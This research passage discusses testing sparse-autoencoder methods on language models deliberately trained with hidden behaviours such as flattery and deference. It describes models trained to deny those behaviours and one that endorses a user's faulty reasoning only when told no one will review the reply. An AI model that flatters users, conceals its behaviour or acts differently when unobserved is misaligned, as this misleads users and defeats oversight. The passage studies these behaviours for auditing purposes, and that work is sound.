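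Before interpreting a null result, researchers should run the whole procedure on a model where it ought to find something. Such a test exposed the sign error in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. For sycophancy, the obvious candidates are models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, along with variants of Qwen 3 14B. One behaviour is constant flattery and another is deferring to users who are wrong, so the collection separates two kinds of sycophancy that may have different mechanisms. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Every version showed its behaviour more strongly than the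 original Llama on 50 test scenarios per model.

SAEs gave little help to an AI agent trying to identify these behaviours. This is weak evidence about causal features, because the agent only read lists of active latents and didn't edit the latents themselves. In one case, the latents pointed towards the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 8B that suits the four-run test better. The model endorses a user's faulty reasoning when the system prompt says that nobody will review the reply, and corrects it when the prompt says that someone will. In one example, a user concludes from two friends' experiences that the standard penalty for breaking a lease is at most a month's rent. The two system prompts differ only in the clause about review, so they already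 form a matched pair. A control model was trained on the same unreviewed prompts, but always with good answers. Any difference that appears in both models must therefore come from the prompt's wording, not the planted sycophancy.

Neither collection identifies the internal features that carry the planted behaviour, so they can't serve as known examples of a single or distributed cause. A stricter control would plant the behaviour in one model through a single chosen direction at one layer. A second model could use many directions that also occur separately in ordinary text. If the dictionary contains these directions, the procedure should count few latents in the first model and many in the second.

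Planted models could also test the missing-feature prediction. If the extra training creates a new direction, that direction should appear in the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on the original model, because that SAE was not trained on it. A new SAE trained on the modified model's conversations should represent the direction with a few latents. If the extra training only strengthens existing features, the original SAE might already have latents for them.

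Even a procedure that passes all these checks might fail on natural sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be more diffuse.
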